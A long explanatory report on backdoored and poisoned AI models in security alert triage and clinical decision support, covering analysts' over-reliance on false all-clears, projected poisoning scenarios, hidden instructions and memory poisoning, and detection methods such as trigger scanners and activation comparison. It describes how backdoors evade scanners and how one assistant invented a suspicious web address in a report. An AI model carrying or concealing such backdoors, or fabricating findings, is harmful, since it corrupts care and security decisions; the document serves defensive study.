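A false all-clear from the agent, the error that would help an intruder go unnoticed, made analysts almost three times as likely to miss a malicious email. False warnings had no significant effect, and Bono concludes that the analysts didn't simply accept the agent's "malicious" verdicts.

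The analysts without AI also raised far more false alarms, so they caught more of these emails partly by flagging more emails overall. *d′*, a standard measure of how well people tell two things apart, is *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate), where *z* converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve. For the emails that the agent marked harmless, *d′* was about 1.34 for analysts without AI and 1.18 for those who saw its verdicts, a gap that could easily be chance. The analysts with the agent could apparently still tell malicious emails from harmless ones nearly as well, but they wanted stronger evidence before overruling it.

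That response was sensible because Bono had told them that 95% of the agent's "not malicious" verdicts were correct. It becomes dangerous when an attacker chooses which emails the agent wrongly labels "not malicious".

Part of the effect may come from the order of the emails. The agent put the ones it labeled malicious first, so the malicious emails it wrongly cleared always came later, when analysts may have been tired or in a hurry. A third group, of 59 analysts, worked in the same order without knowing about the agent. Their miss rate on these emails would show how much the order mattered, but Bono doesn't report it.

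### Overruling alarms more often than all-clears

Banstola and colleagues studied six experienced analysts in their daily work. Over about three months, the analysts ran 108 real alerts through the assistant, choosing when to use it. They reused at least some of its text in 91% of their final reports but kept its verdict in only 67%, which suggests that they were judging the alerts themselves.

When the analysts changed the assistant's verdict, they nearly always made it less severe. The assistant called 38 alerts benign, 40 uncertain and 30 malicious. The published counts imply that the analysts lowered the verdict on eight of the malicious alerts and changed none of the benign ones. They closed 26 of the uncertain alerts as benign and raised two to malicious.

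The analysts often had good reasons. Fifteen of those 26 alerts concerned a kind of network connection that looks suspicious but is common among students who run their own devices. The assistant could not look that up. They may also have been right to accept all 38 benign verdicts, but nobody independently checked those verdicts. The study therefore shows that people can correct an overcautious assistant, but not whether they would notice one that dismissed a real attack.

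The analysts caught some errors. In one report, the assistant named a suspicious web address that appeared neither in the alert nor in any search result. The draft presented the invented address just like a real finding, and an analyst discovered the problem only by asking where it had come from. Banstola and colleagues take this as a sign that the analysts remained vigilant. They also acknowledge that the assistant had no official approval and that analysts used it at their own risk, which may have made them more careful. By the last two weeks, one analyst said, "I don't work tickets without the Companion."

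### Alerts that no analyst sees

In all these experiments, a person saw the wrong advice, whereas Microsoft's product closes emails without human review if it classifies them as harmless. Bono argues that his results support this design, because analysts usually agree with a "not malicious" verdict and reviewing those emails takes time.

The argument for letting an agent close emails without human review is reasonable if the agent rarely misses an attack. If the agent is compromised, this would remove the only human check. Analysts who saw a false all-clear still caught 54% of the malicious emails, but they can't catch any that the agent closes without showing them.

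The share of wrong dismissals that people catch is the share they review multiplied by the share of those they recognize as wrong. Suppose a team reviews a random 5% of closed emails and recognizes 54% of the wrong dismissals among them. It catches 2.7% of all wrong dismissals. Hiding the agent's verdict might raise the recognition rate to the 83% that analysts achieved without AI, but the team would still catch only about 4%. Better training, warnings and explanations all work by raising the recognition rate, so they make no difference if nobody reviews the dismissed cases.

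Automatic closure also distorts what analysts learn about the tool. They see the emails it marks as malicious, so they discover its false alarms, but they learn about a missed attack only if something else reveals it.

Surveys of practitioners also miss errors that nobody noticed. Help Net Security's *The best defense against AI attacks turns out to be a skeptical human* (2026) reports that 63% of 536 IT and security professionals had seen significant shortcomings when AI detects or responds to threats, including confident answers that turned out to be wrong.

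Tsegai and colleagues recommend human review for high-impact decisions. A team that applies this rule would probably have a person review a request to shut down a server. It might not have anyone review a model's decision to close an alert as harmless, because that decision has a high impact only if the model is wrong.

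## How the harm adds up and who bears it

A compromised model can be wrong so seldom that its users hardly notice and still corrupt thousands of decisions, because it handles so many cases. A rough estimate takes five numbers:

corrupted decisions = cases per day × share containing the trigger × share of those answered wrongly × share of wrong answers that nobody catches × days until discovery

The following example is invented. A vendor supplies a diagnostic assistant to 100 hospitals, which together give it 20,000 cases a day. The trigger appears in 0.5% of them, the model answers 60% of those wrongly, staff miss half of the wrong answers, and nobody discovers the backdoor for 270 days:

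20,000 × 0.5% × 60% × 50% × 270 = 8,100

On an average day, 100 cases contain the trigger, the model gets 60 of them wrong, and 30 of those wrong answers get past the staff. Only 0.3% of the model's outputs are wrong because of the backdoor. If ordinary mistakes affect another 5%, they outnumber the backdoor errors by about 17 to one. Each hospital gets about four backdoor errors a week and catches two, which is too few to look like a pattern.

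Three of these inputs are close to published figures. Abtahi and colleagues reviewed 41 security studies, in which attack success rates were typically 60% or more. They estimate that discovery commonly takes 6 to 12 months. In Bono's experiment, analysts who saw a false all-clear missed 46% of the malicious emails. The other two depend on the size of the system and the trigger the attacker picks.

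### The inputs that change the total most

Doubling any of the five numbers doubles the total, but some can change much more than others. If the model answered every trigger case wrongly, the total would rise from 8,100 to 13,500. If staff caught nothing, it would be 16,200. But the trigger could be anything from one patient's name to an age group that includes a fifth of all patients, which would bring the total to 324,000. Defenders have the most to gain from finding the backdoor early, since discovery after 30 days would cut the total to 900.

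The inputs also affect each other. If the trigger appeared in 20% of cases, the backdoor would corrupt 12% of all outputs, and the hospitals would probably notice long before 270 days. An attacker who wants to stay hidden therefore has a reason to choose a rare trigger.

Suppose somebody recognizes the pattern once staff have caught *K* planted errors. If staff miss a share *u* of the errors, then by that time they have missed

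*K* × *u* / (1 − *u*)

The total number of missed errors no longer depends on the number of cases or the frequency of the trigger, which now affect only how soon the backdoor is discovered. If it takes 1,000 caught errors to reveal the backdoor, staff who miss 20% of errors will have let 250 through by then, compared with 1,000 for staff who miss half and 9,000 for staff who miss 90%. If a program acts on the answers and nobody checks them, *u* is 100%, and the total keeps growing until something else exposes the problem.

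The first formula fits cases where an event with its own timetable, such as a yearly review of patients' outcomes, reveals the problem. The second fits cases where alert staff discover it by comparing notes. Most hospitals probably fall in between.

Counting decisions is less useful in security work, where one missed intrusion or one needless shutdown of an important server can do more damage than thousands of smaller errors.

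### From a corrupted decision to an injury

Not all of the 8,100 corrupted decisions would injure a patient. A model may leave heart failure off the list of possible diagnoses for a patient who turns out to have anaemia. A doctor may prescribe the attacker's preferred drug to someone it suits. A pharmacist may refuse the prescription, or the patient may never collect it. If 1% of the decisions led to an injury, 81 patients would be hurt, and at 10% it would be 810. Nobody has measured the actual share for a compromised model.

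Most attack experiments don't measure harm either, because they count an attack as successful when the model gives the attacker's answer. *MPIB* (Lee, Jang and Choi, 2026) comes closer to measuring harm by testing clinical safety under prompt injection.

An accidental software error in British general practice shows that wrong outputs may matter for only a few of the patients who receive them. Doctors use the QRISK2 formula to estimate a patient's chance of a heart attack or stroke within ten years and to decide who might need treatment such as statins. TPP, which sells record software to family doctors, built the formula into its product but left out some medical codes and mismatched others. According to Digital Health's *QRisk2 in TPP “fixed” but up to 270,000 patients affected* (2016), the errors affected 260,000 to 270,000 patients at 2,600 practices. TPP expected that only a "handful"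 had crossed a treatment threshold and would need to see their doctor again. The UK's medicines regulator, the MHRA (2016), also called the overall risk to patients low.

If a handful means 20, fewer than one patient in 10,000 needed a new appointment. Most of the errors were small, and a small error matters only to someone near the threshold for treatment. If doctors offer a drug to everyone with a risk above 10%, a patient scored at 5% instead of 4% gets the same treatment. TPP's errors were accidental and went in both directions. An attacker would aim for errors that change what doctors do, so a larger share would probably cause injury.

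Early estimates of injury can be badly wrong. In May 2018 the British health secretary told Parliament that about 450,000 women in England had missed their final breast screening, and that this might have shortened the lives of between 135 and 270 of them (Postelnicu, *IT error wrongly attributed to breast screening incident in England, review finds*). By the end of the year Public Health England had reduced the estimate of shortened lives to between zero and 34, according to a ministerial statement on Parallel Parliament (2018). Officials had also wrongly blamed a computer algorithm. Investigators of an attack on a diagnostic model would face the same difficulty in estimating harm, because they would have to work out what would have happened to each patient if the model had given the right advice.

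### Late treatment, needless tests and unfair queues

A model's error can harm some patients directly. If the model leaves a woman's heart failure off its list of possible diagnoses, her doctor may treat her for anaemia for two months while her heart gets worse, until she can't breathe lying down and goes to an emergency department. She may recover, but some of the damage may be permanent.

Needless tests harm patients the attacker did not target. Suppose a hospital can do 100 MRI scans a week and doctors normally order 95. If a compromised model adds ten needless scans a week, the waiting list grows by five patients a week, and after nine months about 195 people are waiting for a scan. Everyone on the list waits about two weeks longer, including a patient with a real tumour whose record never contained the trigger. The hospital or its insurers also pay for the extra scans.

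When care is scarce, a model that favours one patient takes care away from another. Abtahi and colleagues imagine an insider who alters 500 to 1,000 of more than 100,000 past transplant records, so that a model trained on them favours certain hospitals or groups of patients. The number of organs stays the same, so the average survival rate might hardly change, even though some patients die waiting for an organ they should have received. The researchers estimate that discovery would take three to five years, because transplants are few and their results take years to appear. They have low confidence in this scenario and in a similar one about intensive care beds during a pandemic.

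### Advice that a seller has paid for

The best-documented case of corrupted decision support involved an ordinary alert program, not a generative model. Practice Fusion gave doctors free health record software and earned part of its revenue from drug companies. According to the US Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million*, the company asked an opioid maker for nearly $1 million to create an alert that would cause doctors to prescribe more long-acting opioids. The opioid maker's marketing department paid for the alert and helped design it.

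The alert encouraged doctors to assess a patient's pain. If the score was above a certain level, the software offered options that included opioid therapy, according to Covington's *Electronic Health Record Company Settles Department of Justice Kickback Probe* (2020). Prosecutors alleged that the companies added this option without regard to whether long-acting opioids were right for the patient.

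Practice Fusion admitted taking the kickbacks and in January 2020 agreed to pay $145 million. The settlement also covered allegations about alerts for thirteen other drug companies, which no court has ruled on. The Department of Justice found that doctors wrote "numerous prescriptions" between 2014 and 2019 after seeing alerts that drug companies had helped to design. The department gave no count of injured patients, and one would be hard to produce because some of those patients needed strong painkillers anyway.

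The case shows that someone will pay to influence medical software and that doctors can use it for years without knowing about the influence. A generative model could serve the same purpose and leave less evidence. Investigators could read Practice Fusion's alert and the rule that triggered it, but a model with a planted bias toward one drug would give each patient's doctor different reasons for prescribing it. The model's weights also contain no rule that investigators could read directly.

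Some companies already try to influence AI assistants in a milder way. Over 60 days, Microsoft (2026) found 50 attempts by 31 companies to plant favourable notes about themselves in assistants' memory, which carries facts from one conversation to the next. The companies hid these instructions behind buttons that offered to summarize a web page. Several of the attempts concerned health advice. All 31 companies were real businesses, and Microsoft says the attempts' effectiveness varied between assistants and over time.

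A patient who once clicked such a button on a clinic's website might later ask her assistant about chest pain and get that clinic's articles as the trusted source. This could be harmless if the articles are good. Microsoft reports no case of a patient being harmed, and its examples of serious consequences are hypothetical.

### False records and the loss of a useful tool

A false entry in a medical record can cause harm long after the consultation. The AI Incident Database's *Patients* page lists a report that an AI scribe, a program that writes up consultations, added a false claim of psychedelic mushroom use to an Australian patient's record. That was an ordinary error, but an attacker could compromise a scribe so that it adds false entries. If it recorded a penicillin allergy that a patient didn't have, later doctors would avoid penicillin even when it was the best antibiotic for her,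 and models that summarized her record would repeat the allergy. The hospital might also train its next model on that record. Replacing the scribe wouldn't remove the false allergy from the record, the summaries or the new model's training data.

Investigators would then have to find the false entries. In the invented example, the model produces 5.4 million outputs in 270 days. If investigators don't know the trigger and spend one minute on each output, the review takes 90,000 hours. If they know the trigger, they need to check only 27,000 cases, which takes 450 hours. Doctors and nurses would do much of this work in time they would otherwise spend with patients.

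Meanwhile the hospital would probably switch the model off, and patients the model had been helping would lose that help. When TPP disabled its calculator, doctors could still use a web version that didn't have the errors. A hospital that relied on a generative model for its daily work might have no such substitute. ICT&health's *Hospital blocks AI tool over patient data concerns* (2026) describes a US health care organization that blocked a decision-support tool because of privacy concerns, not tampering, after a physician had entered information from more than 100 patients' records.

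An extortionist could exploit the fear of corrupted data. AuntMinnieEurope's *When your AI reads the ransom note* quotes Renato Cuocolo of the University of Salerno, who imagines an attacker corrupting a small share of a hospital's data and charging for a list of what is still true. The threat might work even if the attacker had corrupted nothing, because the hospital would have to check all its data to prove the claim false.

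### Three projected attacks

Three of the eight scenarios in Abtahi and colleagues' January 2026 paper trace the kinds of harm described above from the attacker's first step to discovery.

| | Biased medication advice | Fake patients | Shared vendor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Insider with access to feedback data | Organized group that recruits 200–500 people | State, rival company or vendor's own employee |
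| Amount of poison | 100–200 of 1,000–5,000 examples | Less than 0.1% of records | 1,000–2,000 training samples |
| Estimated time to discovery | 6–12 months | More than a year, or never | More than a year |
| Confidence | Medium | Low | Medium |

In the medication scenario, a hospital adapts a model using staff feedback on its answers. An insider adds false feedback, and the model learns to recommend certain drugs when a subtle cue appears in the patient's case. Doctors often disagree about which drug is best, so the biased advice looks like normal variation. The false feedback makes up 2% to 20% of the examples, which is a large share, but an insider might manage it because the dataset is so small. Hillel and colleagues' experiment makes the scenario more credible because false feedback planted false facts in a model, although the experiment didn't use a trigger.

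In the fake-patient scenario, recruits visit real clinics over 12 to 18 months and describe symptoms from a script. An AI scribe accurately records what they say. The health system later trains its diagnostic models on these records. Each visit looks legitimate, and nobody breaks into a computer. Abtahi and colleagues put the cost at up to $200,000. They argue that privacy and anti-discrimination law would make it harder to look for suspicious patterns across patients, though they consider this a practical obstacle rather than an absolute legal barrier.

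This plan seems much less likely to work than the other two. Hundreds of people would have to keep a secret for more than a year. The attacker would also have to guess which records the health system will use for training, and the records of real patients with similar symptoms would contradict the false ones. Abtahi and colleagues call the scenario unprecedented.

In the vendor scenario, someone poisons a medical model before the vendor sells it to between 50 and 200 institutions. Each institution fine-tunes its own copy, but the backdoor survives. Hu and colleagues found with their agents that a backdoor can survive later training, at least in small models. Abtahi and colleagues also cite the attack on SolarWinds, a software company. Intruders altered its product before it reached thousands of organizations. The attack shows that a trusted vendor can unknowingly distribute something harmful,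 but it involved ordinary malicious code, not a behaviour learned in training.

A shared vendor is worrying because no hospital sees the whole pattern. The TPP error, for example, affected over a quarter of a million patients but only about 100 per practice, so a family doctor would have had little chance of noticing it. Sharing a vendor can also help defenders. In the invented example, staff across the 100 hospitals catch 30 planted errors a day in total, which might be enough to reveal the backdoor if they all reported them to one place.

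Abtahi and colleagues rate their confidence as medium for five of the eight scenarios, which studies in related fields support, and low for the other three, which are uncertain extrapolations. None gets the highest rating, which would require direct support from studies relevant to health care. All eight are projections, and Abtahi answered no when asked in Karolinska Institutet's *AI’s promise in health care comes with a hidden vulnerability* (2026) whether such attacks are happening now.

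Their estimates of delay are also expert judgement, since there are no known attacks to time. The paper gives 6 to 12 months in one place and 6 to 24 months in another, and its estimates for five of the eight scenarios exceed a year. Accidents suggest that long delays are realistic. According to an NHS letter published by Pulse, a magazine for British family doctors, TPP discovered its errors in April 2016, but scores may have been wrong since 2009. Nobody had tried to hide those errors. Doctors' representatives told Pulse that, after the first signs of trouble, warnings about possible inaccuracy appeared on screen for some months before TPP withdrew the tool.

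### Why an attack can look like an existing inequality

An attacker who wants to harm one group of patients can benefit because medicine already treats some groups worse. Doctors who find that a model misses more cancers in one group have several familiar explanations. The training data may have included too few of these patients, their scans may come from older machines, or they may reach the hospital with more advanced disease. These explanations are usually right, so it makes sense to check them first.

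Ordinary algorithms have produced such gaps without any attacker. Abtahi and colleagues cite a kidney function formula that adjusted for race and delayed Black patients' access to transplant evaluation for decades, until it was removed in 2022. The AI Incident Database has an entry on chest X-ray programs that showed racial, gender and socioeconomic bias. A planted failure with the same effect would look like ordinary bias.

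A single hospital may see too few cases to detect a backdoor. Suppose a clean model misses 15% of cancers in one group and 10% in everyone else, and a backdoor raises the group's figure to 20%. In a hospital that sees 100 cancers in this group each year, the misses rise from about 15 to 20, but a clean model would miss 20 or more by chance in about one year out of ten. Investigators could compare results with other hospitals, but if those hospitals use the same vendor's model, the same gap will appear there too and will seem to come from the patients rather than the model.

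A hospital that blames the gap on a lack of data may try the usual remedy of collecting more clean examples from the group and retraining the model, but this doesn't reliably remove a backdoor. If the backdoor survives, these patients would continue to get worse care from a model the hospital believes it has fixed.

These patients often have the least protection. A patient who can easily get a second opinion may learn of a missed cancer within weeks, but one who waited months for the first appointment may not. Treating every disparity as possible sabotage would still be a mistake, because it would draw attention away from the causes of nearly all disparities.

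### The search for a confirmed clinical case

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no publicly confirmed case in which a deliberately compromised generative model harmed a patient. The AI Incident Database lists many other incidents that affected patients, including a lawsuit over an insurer's use of an allegedly faulty algorithm to deny care, two strokes that patients allegedly suffered after surgery with an AI-enabled navigation system, and a transcription tool that reportedly invented text. In Brazil, AI-assisted ranking of patients for hospital beds allegedly delayed intensive care before a patient's death. These are reports of ordinary failures rather than deliberate compromise, and several are still only allegations.

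One entry in the AI Incident Database describes a wrong recommendation that apparently caused no injury. At a Nevada hospital, a sepsis alert reportedly prompted staff to give intravenous fluid to a dialysis patient. Extra fluid can be dangerous for dialysis patients because their kidneys can't remove it. According to the entry, clinicians intervened in time.

Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, sorts the 148 incidents that the database added between May and July 2026 into ten themes. None of the themes is tampering with clinical models. The most similar attack came from outside medicine, where somebody hid instructions in a Brazilian labour-court petition, reportedly to manipulate an AI system called Galileu. Hauke and colleagues' discharge letters also carried hidden instructions. Atherton warns that the themes don't measure how often each kind of harm occurs, since they partly reflect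 what the editors chose to research.

Some database entries that look like clinical attacks are experiments. The thalidomide study used simulated patients, but it appears in the AI Incident Database through Korea JoongAng Daily's *AI chatbot vulnerability produces unsafe medical recommendations, Korean research team finds* (2026). The OECD's separate monitor also has an entry for it, *Medical AI Chatbots Vulnerable to Prompt Injection Attacks, Risking Harmful Advice* (2026). More than 94% of the interactions with planted text were unsafe. These made up half of the interactions tested, but the newspaper applied the rate to all of them.

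The OECD monitor's entry on Microsoft's discovery, *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026), gives the number of companies as over 50, but Microsoft counted 31 companies and about 50 prompts. An AI system generated the monitor's summary, so its figures need checking against the original source.

An anonymous article on AI Security Wire's *Incident Report* page claims a confirmed attack on an NHS hospital trust, in which an attacker tampered with 340 to 400 chest X-rays over six weeks. It names neither the trust nor the software's maker, and no official statement or news report seems to support it. Even if the story is true, the attacker altered images sent to a screening program, not a generative model, and a radiologist reviewed every case the program flagged.

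Most of the hospital incidents confirmed in recent months concern privacy. For example, Johns Hopkins notified 3,182 patients after a worker uploaded their data to an AI tool that the hospital hadn't approved (Diaz, 2026, *Johns Hopkins alerts 3,182 patients after worker uploads data*). Exposed data is easier to confirm than altered advice because a hospital can see which files left its systems and whose names were in them.

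The lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that none has occurred. ECRI, a US patient-safety organization, extended its reporting network to AI errors only in August 2026 (Taylor, 2026, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*). A doctor who reports a wrong recommendation usually can't tell whether someone caused the error deliberately. If an attack takes a year to discover, one that began in the spring of 2026 would probably still be hidden. Vendors also have reason to keep quiet about a compromise, since they could lose customers and be sued.

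The lack of reported attacks is evidence against frequent, crude ones. If a widely used model had been recommending thalidomide to pregnant women, doctors and pharmacists would have reported it quickly. It is much weaker evidence against an attack that shifts prescriptions from one acceptable drug to another, or that makes a model slightly worse for patients who already get poor care. Practice Fusion's sponsored alerts appeared on doctors' screens for years before prosecutors established who had paid for them.

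## How a compromised model can be found and its harm limited

### Why random tests miss a rare trigger

The obvious way to look for a backdoor is to run the model on past cases and compare its answers with what turned out to be true. This can work only if some of the cases contain the trigger. If a share *p* of all cases contains it, the chance that *n* randomly chosen cases include at least one is

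1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

For a 95% chance, *n* must be about 3/*p*. A backdoor that works only some of the time takes more tests.

| Share of cases with the trigger | Tests for a 95% chance of meeting it once | Tests for a 95% chance of one planted error, if the backdoor works 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 30 | about 50 |
| 1% | about 300 | about 500 |
| 0.1% | about 3,000 | about 5,000 |
| 0.01% | about 30,000 | about 50,000 |

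One planted error is also easy to overlook. If the trigger occurs in 0.1% of cases, 5,000 tests would produce about three planted errors, while a model with an ordinary error rate of 5% would make about 250 other mistakes. A team that needed 20 planted errors to see a pattern would have to run about 33,000 tests. If the right answers weren't already on file and a doctor spent ten minutes judging each of the model's answers, even 3,000 tests would take 500 hours.

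### Tests on chosen groups

Testing a model on one patient group at a time can make a rare trigger common in the test cases. Suppose the trigger is a blood disorder that one patient in 1,000 has. If a hospital tests the model on 30 patients with that disorder, all 30 cases contain the trigger. A backdoor that works 60% of the time would produce about 18 wrong answers, while a clean model that is wrong 10% of the time would produce about three.

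But the hospital has to choose the right group to test, and an attacker can combine characteristics. There are 1,140 ways to choose three characteristics from a list of 20, so testing 30 patients for each combination would take 34,200 cases. At the usual 5% significance level, about 57 of those groups would look suspicious by chance even if the model were clean.

A hospital can still find hints of a backdoor by checking error rates in a broader group of patients than those who trigger it. If the trigger is being over 80 and taking a particular drug, and a tenth of patients over 80 take it, the backdoor would raise the overall error rate among patients over 80 from 10% to 15%. The hospital would need about 250 patients over 80 to have a good chance of noticing the increase.

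A tester can also change one detail of a case and run it again. For example, the tester could change only the age in the record of a patient with heart failure and see whether heart failure disappears from the model's list of diagnoses. This rules out other differences between patients as the cause, but the tester still has to think of the right detail. The trigger might be a phrase or a date that no list of patient groups would include.

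### Searching a model for its trigger

Someone who has the model's files can look for the trigger without having to guess it. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that Microsoft announced in February 2026. The scanner relies on the paper's finding that backdoored models tend to memorize poisoned examples better than clean ones.

The scanner gives the model only the formatting that normally comes just before a user's message, then collects what the model writes under 510 settings. A backdoored model often reproduces poisoned examples, including the trigger. The scanner picks out strings that recur in this text and places each before a few simple questions. A string is suspicious if the model processes it almost separately from the question, the next words become more predictable, and the answer differs from the usual one. The scanner then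 tries the ten most suspicious strings on more questions and reports a backdoor if any changes the answers enough.

| Planted behaviour | Backdoored models | Backdoors found |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating a fixed hostile sentence | 41 | 36 (88%) |
| Writing insecure computer code | 6 | 5 (83%) |

The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. Scanning 13 clean models for the first behaviour produced no false alarms. In the five missed cases, the scanner either failed to isolate the trigger from the model's output or didn't rank it among the top ten strings.

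All 41 models had the same trigger and the same hostile sentence. The 88% detection rate is therefore evidence that the scanner can usually find this backdoor in several families of models, but not that it would find 88% of the backdoors attackers might plant.

Thirteen clean models are also too few to establish a low false-alarm rate, since the true rate could be as high as about 20%. Even a 2% rate would be a problem on a public hub. If ten of 10,000 uploaded models had backdoors, the scanner would find about nine of them and wrongly flag about 200 clean models.

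The scanner doesn't have to recover the exact trigger. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the original trigger can also produce the harmful answers. But Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could train a model to ignore inputs that only resemble the trigger.

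### Backdoors the scanner may miss

Microsoft says the scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response, and it recommends using the scanner alongside other defences. The scanner also needs the model's files, so a hospital that uses a commercial model only over the internet would have to ask the vendor to run the scan.

A medical backdoor could be harder to find than those in the test. If it makes the model leave heart failure out of its lists of diagnoses, the lists will still differ from patient to patient, so there is no fixed response to detect. If the trigger is an age group, records can express it in many ways, while the scanner searches for a particular string. In alert triage, a model that answers only "benign" or "malicious" often repeats the same answer in normal use, so a backdoor that makes it repeat "benign" might not stand out.

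Detection also depends on how the attacker altered the model. Bullwinkel and colleagues studied backdoors planted by fine-tuning, but if someone edits a false fact directly into the weights, there are no poisoned examples for the model to memorize. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) points out that a search for triggers can't find poisoning that doesn't use one.

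### Comparing a suspect model with a clean one

A different method is better suited to triggers defined by their meaning, such as a patient's condition. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) train a public model, which they assume is clean, to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. Few if any of these prompts contain the trigger, so the public model learns the suspect's normal behaviour without the backdoor. The researchers then run both models on 518 groups of ten prompts and rank the groups by how much the models' internal activity differs.

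One test model had a backdoor that responded only to users who sounded obsessed with Harry Potter. Ordinary prompts about Harry Potter didn't set it off, but they still ranked first among the 518 groups of prompts. That ranking would have shown an investigator who knew nothing about the backdoor where to look.

The researchers tested eight backdoored models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When prompts contained the actual trigger, the difference between the suspect model and its imitation was at least about seven standard deviations above normal for every model. The difference was smallest for a backdoor that required two conditions at once, which is also the hardest kind to find by testing groups.

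A hospital wouldn't have prompts containing the actual trigger, so it would depend on related prompts ranking high. That doesn't help much when the trigger is an arbitrary string, which has no related prompts. The researchers had also placed a few prompt groups close to the triggers. Even a clean model has ten highest-ranked groups, so a person still has to judge whether they reveal anything suspicious.

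Haselhorst and colleagues also tried to hide the Harry Potter backdoor by training the suspect model to keep its internal activity close to a clean model's. In one version, the Harry Potter group fell from first place to 31st, but the backdoor then worked only 48% of the time and activated in 8% of cases where it should have stayed inactive. They conclude that an attacker can't hide the signal without weakening the backdoor. Some attackers might accept a weaker backdoor, because one that hides half of the alerts an intruder triggers is still useful.

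On this same backdoor, Haselhorst and colleagues found only weak evidence of the memorization that Microsoft's scanner relies on, so a team with the model's files has good reason to use both methods.

### Unusually large weights

A simpler comparison uses only the weights. In *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, Yang, Jin and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.3 70B on medical data that was 0%, 50% or 100% poisoned. The fine-tuning stored its changes in separate matrices of weights, and the largest values in those matrices tended to be bigger when more of the data was poisoned.

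The researchers acknowledge that this method is hard to use without a clean model for comparison, because nobody can tell whether one model's weights are unusually large. Poisoning half the data is also a far cruder attack than a backdoor that depends on a few hundred examples, which might not change the weights enough to notice.

The team also tried shrinking the largest weights in a poisoned model. This lowered the success rate of the attack aimed at causing needless X-rays from 100% to 72%, but lowered it less on the tasks most vulnerable to poisoning.

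### Removing a backdoor once it is known

When investigators know the trigger, they can study how it works inside the model. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined models that switched from English to French or German after a fixed sequence of words. Certain patterns of internal activity distinguished prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly, but these patterns didn't necessarily control the behaviour. Suppressing some other patterns stopped the switching. A hospital that tried this repair would therefore have to test whether the harmful behaviour had stopped.

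A team may know what behaviour it fears, such as a security model dismissing a password theft, but not what would trigger it. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from a known behaviour to a trigger defined by its meaning. They succeeded with simple backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### Checking answers against medical facts

A hospital without access to the weights can still check each answer before a doctor sees it. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber and colleagues compared models' statements with a knowledge graph, a database of relationships such as which drug treats which disease. This check caught 91.9% of the harmful content, with an F1 score of 85.7%.

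F1 combines recall, the share of harmful passages that the screen catches, with precision, the share of its alarms that are correct:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A recall of 91.9% and an F1 of 85.7% imply a precision of about 80.3%, so roughly one alarm in five was false. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* gives the precision as 81.3%, but that would make F1 86.3%, so one of the figures is probably a misprint.

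Precision would fall in a clinic where harmful answers were rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 answers are harmful and the screen wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones. It would catch 92 of the harmful answers and raise 495 false alarms, so only about one alarm in six would be correct. Doctors who see that many false alarms may start to ignore the alarms.

The screen is most useful when the model's output contains a false claim about medicine in general, for example that insulin treats low blood sugar. It can't detect that the model has left out a diagnosis. It could also pass a true statement that is dangerous for a particular patient, such as "ibuprofen relieves pain" for someone who takes warfarin.

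Other rules can use the patient's record. Abtahi and colleagues suggest having software flag drug combinations that established medical rules forbid. They also recommend systems that must base their answers on measurements people can check. One orthodontic program, for instance, turns a video of a smile into 13 points on the face and eight measurements. A poisoned model would be easy to catch if it placed a point where no face could have one, but an attacker could avoid detection by keeping errors within the normal range.

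### How an attacker can poison the fact checker

Knowledge graphs can contain planted falsehoods too, because researchers often build them automatically from medical papers. In *Poisoning medical knowledge using large language models*, Yang, Xu and colleagues built one from about 3.8 million papers, covering 16,468 drugs and 5,379 diseases. They used it to rank drugs by their apparent relevance to a disease. Adding a single fake abstract, written by a language model, moved 71.3% of the drug–disease pairs they tested from the top 1,000 into the top ten.

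A strict filter for suspicious links reduced the effect. Graphs were more resistant when they were built from peer-reviewed papers rather than preprints, and when they were larger and contained more kinds of information. New and rare drugs were easier to promote, presumably because fewer genuine papers mention them. Using GPT-4 to look for the fake papers helped little, since 78.2% of them passed even a strict check.

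This graph suggested possible treatments to researchers, whereas Alber and colleagues used theirs to check individual statements, so the experiment doesn't show that their screen would fail. But it reveals a weakness in relying on any automatically built graph, because one fake paper could end up in both a model's training data and the graph meant to catch the model's errors.

### Asking in different words

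A model that has learned harmful answers to particular prompts may give them less often when the prompts are reworded. Yang, Jin and colleagues had GPT-4o reword the prompts and measured the average change in attack success rate across their medical tasks.

| Attack | Change for GPT-4o | Change for Llama-3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions | −33.4% | −5.7% |
| Poisoned fine-tuning | −42.7% | −16.9% |
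| Poisoned fine-tuning that included reworded prompts | −10.5% | +1.1% |

Rewording helped GPT-4o most, possibly because GPT-4o had also done the rewording. It helped much less when the attacker had prepared for it, and in that case it did not help Llama.

A hospital could also word each question in two ways and investigate when the answers differ. This wouldn't help if the trigger were a fact about the patient, such as being 82 years old, because both wordings would include it. A record that left out the patient's age would be unsafe to rely on.

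Having another model check the answers for signs of tampering doesn't seem reliable either. When the researchers asked GPT-4 to tell clean answers from malicious ones, its accuracy was below 1%. Guessing would have scored 50% if half the answers were malicious, so the figure may be the share of malicious answers that GPT-4 recognized.

### Comparing independent models

A second model is more useful if it works on the case itself instead of judging the first model's answer. Suppose two models each read the same 10,000 records and normally disagree on 5% of them. The first has a backdoor whose trigger appears in 10 of the records and causes errors in six of them. If the second model gets five of those six right, total disagreements rise from about 500 to 505. The total varies by more than 20 between batches by chance, so the hospital could not detect the backdoor from this increase.

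The comparison could still protect patients if a doctor reviewed every disagreement. She would read about 505 records instead of 10,000, and they would include five of the six planted errors. Whether she caught them would depend on her judgement, and the hospital would have to pay for the extra model and her time.

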